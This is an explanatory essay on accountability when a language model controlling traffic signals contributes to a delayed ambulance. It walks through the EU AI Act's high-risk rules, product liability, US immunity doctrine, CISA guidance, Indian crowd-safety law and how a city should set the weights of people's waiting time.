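Suppose a crash blocks the northern approach to an intersection at 5:40 p.m. A language model that adjusts the signal controller processes the crash report but lowers the weight of the wrong road. The blocked approach keeps getting long green lights while traffic on the open road backs up. An ambulance stuck in that queue arrives nine minutes late, and the patient dies.

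At least five parties could have contributed.

| Party | Possible failure | Record that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Data provider | A navigation app reported the crash on the wrong road | The original report and its time stamp |
| Model developer | The model misread a correct report | The exact prompt, the answer and the model version |
| System supplier | The software sent a faulty weight to the controller without an effective check | A log of checks and commands |
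| Operator | Someone in the control room ignored an alarm | The alarm log and the staff roster |
| City | Managers skipped the incident tests or gave one person too many intersections to watch | Test reports, approvals and the contract |

Harm can have more than one cause. In the virtual police system, the published algorithm passes weights to the controller even when its checker rejects them, so a death could result from both the model's mistake and the supplier's design.

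Investigators need the model's original output, because the same query may produce a different answer later, or the supplier may have replaced the model. They also need logs with synchronized clocks. If the alarm log runs 90 seconds ahead of the signal log, they can't tell whether the operator had time to act.

They would also have to work out what would have happened without the model. Ordinary max pressure, with its saturation flow uncorrected, might also have favoured the blocked road. If a simulator replay suggests that the ambulance would have been six minutes late under the old controller, the model accounts for only three of the nine minutes of delay. Doctors would then have to judge whether those three minutes mattered.

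### When EU law treats a signal system as high-risk

The EU's AI Act sets its heaviest duties for systems it classifies as high-risk. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI intended as a safety component in managing and operating road traffic (Annex III, point 2).

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a July 2026 amendment, clarified what counts as a safety component. A system qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. A system used solely to improve performance, efficiency or convenience does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

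The provider determines the intended purpose, so it could describe its signal controller as a tool for shortening queues. That description alone would not determine the controller's legal classification if a malfunction could endanger people.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give AI that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights as an example of a high-risk system. Another example, very close to the case above, is a controller that exchanges data with road users and could cause gridlock or obstruct ambulances if it malfunctioned.

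The guidelines also recommend considering whether a backup system could prevent the harm. The malfunction monitor in the signal cabinet would not have helped the ambulance because it checks only the lamps, although a supplier could cite it as a backup.

The guidelines leave a bigger gap by applying the high-risk category only to operators that a member state has identified as critical entities under a separate directive on essential services. They also exclude public bodies for which traffic management is not an essential part of their general activity. Two neighbouring towns could use the same model and have different duties. The public may not know which town has them, because an operator does not have to disclose its critical-entity status to suppliers. The European Commission notes that a critical entity can still demand compliance in its contract without revealing why.

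The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) date from May 2026, before the amendment, so the final version may differ. According to the draft, such guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The Act also excludes software that only follows rules written entirely by people, so it probably excludes basic max pressure controllers. If an engineer typed the same wrong weight into such a controller, the ambulance would be just as late, but the AI Act would not apply.

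### Advice and crowd counts

The table applies the draft guidelines to the kinds of system described so far. The first four rows cover the case where the road operator is a critical entity.

| System | Likely class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Language model that chooses signal phases | High-risk | It changes the lights |
| Language model that adjusts a controller's weights | High-risk | It changes the lights indirectly |
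| Language model that drafts tomorrow's timing plan for an engineer to approve | Unclear | No example matches it |
| Assistant that answers questions about traffic data | Not high-risk | It provides analysis and triggers no change |
| Software that counts people per square metre | Probably not high-risk | It identifies nobody and does not manage road traffic |
| Software that judges a concert crowd's mood from faces and voices | High-risk | It recognises emotions from biometric data |

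A system that only gives advice may still count as a safety component. The guidelines classify a real-time translation tool as high-risk when transport staff need it to communicate with drivers, even though it controls nothing. In the electricity sector, they exclude a system that warns the control room of possible outages, because it is only one precaution among several. By that reasoning, an advisory system could become a safety component once staff can no longer work safely without it.

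Under the Act, a mood detector that sends guards to an aggressive part of a stadium is high-risk, but a density counter that could prevent a fatal crush probably is not. This is because the Act protects people from intrusive analysis of their bodies but has no category for crowd safety. A crowd system might still be high-risk under another part of Annex III, which covers emergency dispatch, if it determines where to send ambulances or police first.

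Counting people does not require knowing who they are, so an organiser can measure density without storing faces. The privacy risk grows when the same cameras gain other functions. Under the draft guidelines, following a suspect between cameras by clothing colour and body outline falls outside the high-risk biometric category because the software does not match biometric data, though someone in the crowd may feel just as closely watched. The law governing the French trial banned identification, and a city could write the same limit into its contract, along with a deadline for deleting the video.

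### Logs, oversight and the 2027 deadline

If a signal system is high-risk, the AI Act requires it to record events automatically. Its design must let people understand its limits, override it and stop it. The city, as the deployer, must:

- follow the supplier's instructions
- assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it
- check that the input data it controls is suitable
- suspend the system and inform the supplier and the authorities if it appears dangerous
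- keep the logs under its control for at least six months.

The supplier must report a serious incident to the national authority. If someone dies, it must do so within ten days of learning of the incident. The Act includes deaths that a malfunction causes indirectly, so a death resulting from the delayed ambulance would probably count.

A city can also take on the supplier's duties by connecting a general-purpose chatbot to its signals, because this changes the chatbot's purpose and makes the city the provider of a high-risk system. Under the amendment, in the text published by the Council of the European Union (2026), the original provider must then share documentation, known failures and access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. A city that ignores such a condition could be responsible for a model it can't inspect.

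The amendment also requires the provider of a high-risk system and the company that supplies its AI model to agree in writing on the information and technical access needed to comply. This should make it easier to trace a fault from the signal back to the model.

Public bodies must normally assess how a high-risk system listed in Annex III would affect fundamental rights before they deploy it. Article 27 exempts systems in the critical-infrastructure category, which includes road traffic. Within that article, the amendment changes only the rules on data-protection assessments and a questionnaire template, so the exemption remains. A city can therefore install a signal system that favours some road users over others without assessing its effects on their fundamental rights.

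These high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027. In *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*, the European transport technology association ERTICO calls the result more proportionate and friendly to innovation. Euronews (2026) reported that others see it as "quiet deregulation". The delay gives regulators time to finish technical standards, but cities can install these systems before the duties apply.

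### Suing over defective software

The AI Act sets out what companies and cities must do, but not who compensates the patient's family. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive partly covers this. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product, whether it runs in the signal cabinet or on a remote server.

The family would have to show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the death. They would not have to prove that anyone was careless. They could claim against the system supplier, and also against the model developer if the model was a defective component. If both are liable, the family can recover the full amount from either.

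The data provider's position is less clear. The directive covers digital services that a product needs to work, though it does not treat information itself as a product. Its recitals give the example of a continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system. A live incident feed built into a signal system looks similar to that example, unlike a single mistaken report from a driver.

A court can order the supplier to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the family has shown to be likely. The supplier can argue that nobody could have discovered the defect when it sold the product, but this defence is hard to use for hallucination because the problem is so well known.

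The family has three years to sue once they know about the harm, the defect and the company responsible. The AI Act only requires a city to keep logs for six months, so unless another law requires longer, the city could lawfully delete the best evidence long before a claim arrives.

The directive covers manufacturers and sellers, so it does not cover a city that only uses the software. National law still governs claims that the city supervised the software badly. The European Commission proposed common rules on proving fault in AI cases but later withdrew them.

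### American standards and immunity

American law regulates traffic signals in detail but places few requirements on the software that decides which traffic gets a green light. The national Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices and its state versions specify what drivers must see, such as the order of the lights and the purpose of the yellow. A language model controlling the signals could follow all these rules and still keep an ambulance waiting at a long red light.

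Whether the family could sue the city depends on the state. Public bodies are generally immune unless a law allows the claim, and many states protect decisions that involve planning or policy. In *Weiss v. Fote* (1960), New York's highest court considered whether Buffalo had set too short an interval between one road's green light and the next road's. It held that the city was not liable for a plan officials had adopted after adequate study and on a reasonable basis.

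California law similarly protects reasonable designs that an authorised official approved in advance. A timing plan that an engineer reviewed the day before fits that description fairly well, but a signal phase that a model chose two seconds ago does not, because no official considered it. The city could argue that officials approved the system as a whole, but the strength of that argument would depend on how well they had tested it. Immunity might therefore give cities a reason to keep people in charge of timing plans, though no court appears to have ruled on a signal controlled by a language model.

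A city's immunity does not automatically protect its suppliers. But the United States has no national law that treats software as a product for liability purposes, so suppliers' liability again varies by state.

California also requires its own departments to complete a risk assessment before buying a generative AI tool, and they consult the state's technology department about the riskier ones. These rules followed the governor's 2023 order on generative AI. Preston (2025), in *Innovations in Transportation*, told the state's transport commissioners that Caltrans had set up a Data and Artificial Intelligence Office and was still developing its overall AI strategy. The memo mentions a governance framework for responsible and ethical use but doesn't describe its rules. Outsiders would learn more from a published risk assessment for Traffic Mobility Insights than from the memo's mention of a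 framework.

### Official guidance on language models and safety decisions

Cybersecurity agencies have taken the clearest official position on language models. On 3 December, nine agencies from seven countries published CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CISA is the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and operational technology means computer systems that control physical equipment. The guidance lists automated vehicle traffic among the systems that can harm people.

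It advises that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these systems, because they may be unreliable and can hallucinate. It places language models mainly in business networks, where they work on data exported from the control system, and predictive models closer to the equipment.

How much this rules out depends on what counts as a safety decision. Setting the minimum yellow time certainly counts, but choosing between two open roads with similar queues probably doesn't, unless an ambulance is in one of the queues. A language model that picks every phase would make both kinds of decision and might fail to distinguish between them.

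The guidance recommends limiting AI control unless a person is involved, but does not ban it altogether. It warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them. Operators should also set performance thresholds for returning to conventional automation. Before buying anything, they should check whether an established tool would do the job. For a city, that means comparing a language model with max pressure signal control.

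Some of CISA's advice would help in the ambulance case. The agency recommends logging inputs, outputs and times, and giving the AI its own identity in the log so that investigators can tell its commands from those of staff. The guidance is voluntary, but a lawyer could cite it as evidence of what a careful city would have done.

### Organisers and police in India

In a crowd disaster in India, the police are often responsible for the public roads outside the venue and the organisers for the site they run. Organisers are also responsible for meeting the conditions in their permit. The details vary because Indian law gives states control over policing and public order. The Police Act of 1861, which some states have replaced with their own laws, lets senior officers license and direct processions and assemblies on public roads, and makes the police responsible for keeping order there.

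Either side can face criminal charges. Causing death by negligence carries up to five years in prison, and prosecutors can bring the more serious charge of culpable homicide if the accused knew their actions were likely to kill.

Compensation follows different rules. After a fire at Delhi's Uphaar cinema killed 59 people in 1997, many of whom could not get out, India's Supreme Court ordered the owners to pay 85 per cent of the compensation and the public electricity supplier 15 per cent. It did not hold the police or the city liable for how they had licensed the building. So an organiser can be made to pay for a risk that officials had approved.

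The weak point is the boundary between the organiser's area and the police's. In both Bengaluru and Kolkata, danger built up outside the gate, and when an organiser stops admitting people, the crowd on the police's side gets denser. The permit should name one person who can halt entry and clear the road at the same time.

After the Bengaluru crowd crush, the Karnataka government introduced a bill that would require event organisers to get police permission and make organisers liable for compensation. Stronger duties for organisers may improve planning, but they could also let the police disclaim responsibility for the road outside the venue.

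Crowd software provides evidence of who knew what. If a police command centre receives an alert at 7:20 and the crush begins at 7:40, officers will find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen it. This is good for accountability, but it may discourage organisers from buying a system whose log could be used to convict them. A law requiring large events to measure crowd density would stop organisers from gaining a legal advantage by not monitoring the crowd.

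### Whose waiting time counts

A signal system can work as designed and still treat people unfairly. Suppose engineers compare two timing plans for a busy intersection. Plan A gives the main road long green lights, and plan B switches more often. Cars carry 1.2 people on average, and each of the ten buses an hour carries 40.

| Group | People per hour | Average wait, plan A | Average wait, plan B |
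|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 cars on the main road | 1,440 | 15 seconds | 22 seconds |
| 150 cars on the side street | 180 | 60 seconds | 38 seconds |
| 10 buses on the side street | 400 | 60 seconds | 38 seconds |
| Pedestrians | 300 | 55 seconds | 35 seconds |

Plan A causes less total delay to vehicles (7.7 hours against 9.0), but plan B causes less total delay to people (17.8 hours against 20.3). A controller trained to minimise vehicle delay would always choose plan A, and its developers could truthfully report that it had cut delay.

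Counting people still leaves a choice. The general formula is:

$$D=\sum_i w_i\,n_i\,d_i$$

$n_i$ is the number of people in a group, $d_i$ is their average wait and $w_i$ is the weight given to each second of their time. If the buses took another route and all weights were 1, the two plans would be almost equal, at about 13.6 hours each. If pedestrians' time then had a weight of 1.5, perhaps because they wait in the rain, plan B would be better, with a total of 15.1 hours compared with 15.9 for the other plan.

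Traffic data cannot determine that weight. Mirjalili (2026) makes a similar point in *AI-powered traffic lights are coming to an intersection near you*, which discusses a trial planned in Moreton Bay, Australia. He imagines a school crossing where cars, a full bus, a cyclist and children are all waiting, and argues that cities should decide their public goals before they choose the technology.

Elected councils should set the weights, because voters can remove them. Engineers should first show the councils how each option affects every group's wait. The city should then publish the weights and the measured waits, including the longest ones.

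With a language model, the weights may be implicit in an instruction such as "give priority to the main corridor". The city can publish that instruction, but residents can't use it to calculate how long they will wait. The model might also apply it differently after an update. Measured waits therefore matter even more for a language model than for a controller with explicit weights.

### Contracts, incident reports and the off switch

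A city can use its purchase contract to require most of the evidence it would need after an accident, without waiting for a new law. CISA recommends making suppliers disclose which AI features a product contains, where its models run and how they use the operator's data. Suppliers should also report any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. A city could also require a minimum accuracy, which the Caltrans trial contract lacked, and advance notice of every model update.

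Contracts work best for large buyers. A town with ten signals has little bargaining power with a supplier that sells to hundreds of cities, so small towns would do better to buy jointly or copy a standard contract. A contract also binds only the parties who sign it, which leaves out other people the system affects, such as a patient in an ambulance.

Incident reporting lets cities learn from one another. If a fault seriously delays an ambulance once every 20 years in a typical city, each city will see its own case as bad luck. Fifty cities that use the same model and share their reports would find two or three cases a year, enough to look for a common cause. Reports of near misses would reveal the pattern sooner. Suppliers and cities may hide incidents and near misses if they fear lawsuits. Confidential reporting, as used in aviation, could help, provided it does not keep evidence from a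 victim's family.

The AI Act lets providers of high-risk traffic systems assess their own compliance, a weakness that independent tests would address. An outside laboratory could test how each system handles blocked roads, false reports and failed detectors, and publish the worst results. Cost is a reasonable objection, especially for small towns. If a test costs €200,000, a city with 1,000 signals pays €200 per signal, while a town with ten pays €20,000 per signal. Sharing one test for each version of a product would avoid most of the duplication, but each city would still have to test its own settings.

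Public registers would let residents see which systems are in use. Amsterdam and Helsinki have published registers of city algorithms since 2020. Under the AI Act, road-traffic systems must be listed in national registers rather than the EU-wide database that covers most other high-risk uses. There is some justification for secrecy, because traffic signals can be attacked. Mirjalili describes a study showing that an attacker could freeze lights or change their timing in a network of 100 signals. A useful entry could still list the supplier, the model's level of authority, its test results and the person responsible, without describing the network.

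Suppliers also object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. Most of the records in the ambulance case would not, because they are inputs, answers and commands rather than the model's parameters. A carefully engineered prompt may have commercial value, but an investigator can examine it confidentially.

Storage is also a weak objection to keeping logs for much longer than the AI Act's six months. If each decision produces 10 kilobytes of text and an intersection makes 2,880 decisions a day, 1,000 intersections produce about 32 terabytes in three years, which fits on a few hard drives.

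CISA recommends that contracts specify when the operator can disable AI features and leave that control with the operator. The clause is of little use if the old controller is gone, its timing plans are five years out of date or the supplier charges a penalty for stopping. The city has to keep paying for a working alternative, and it should name the people on each shift who may switch to it without calling the supplier first.
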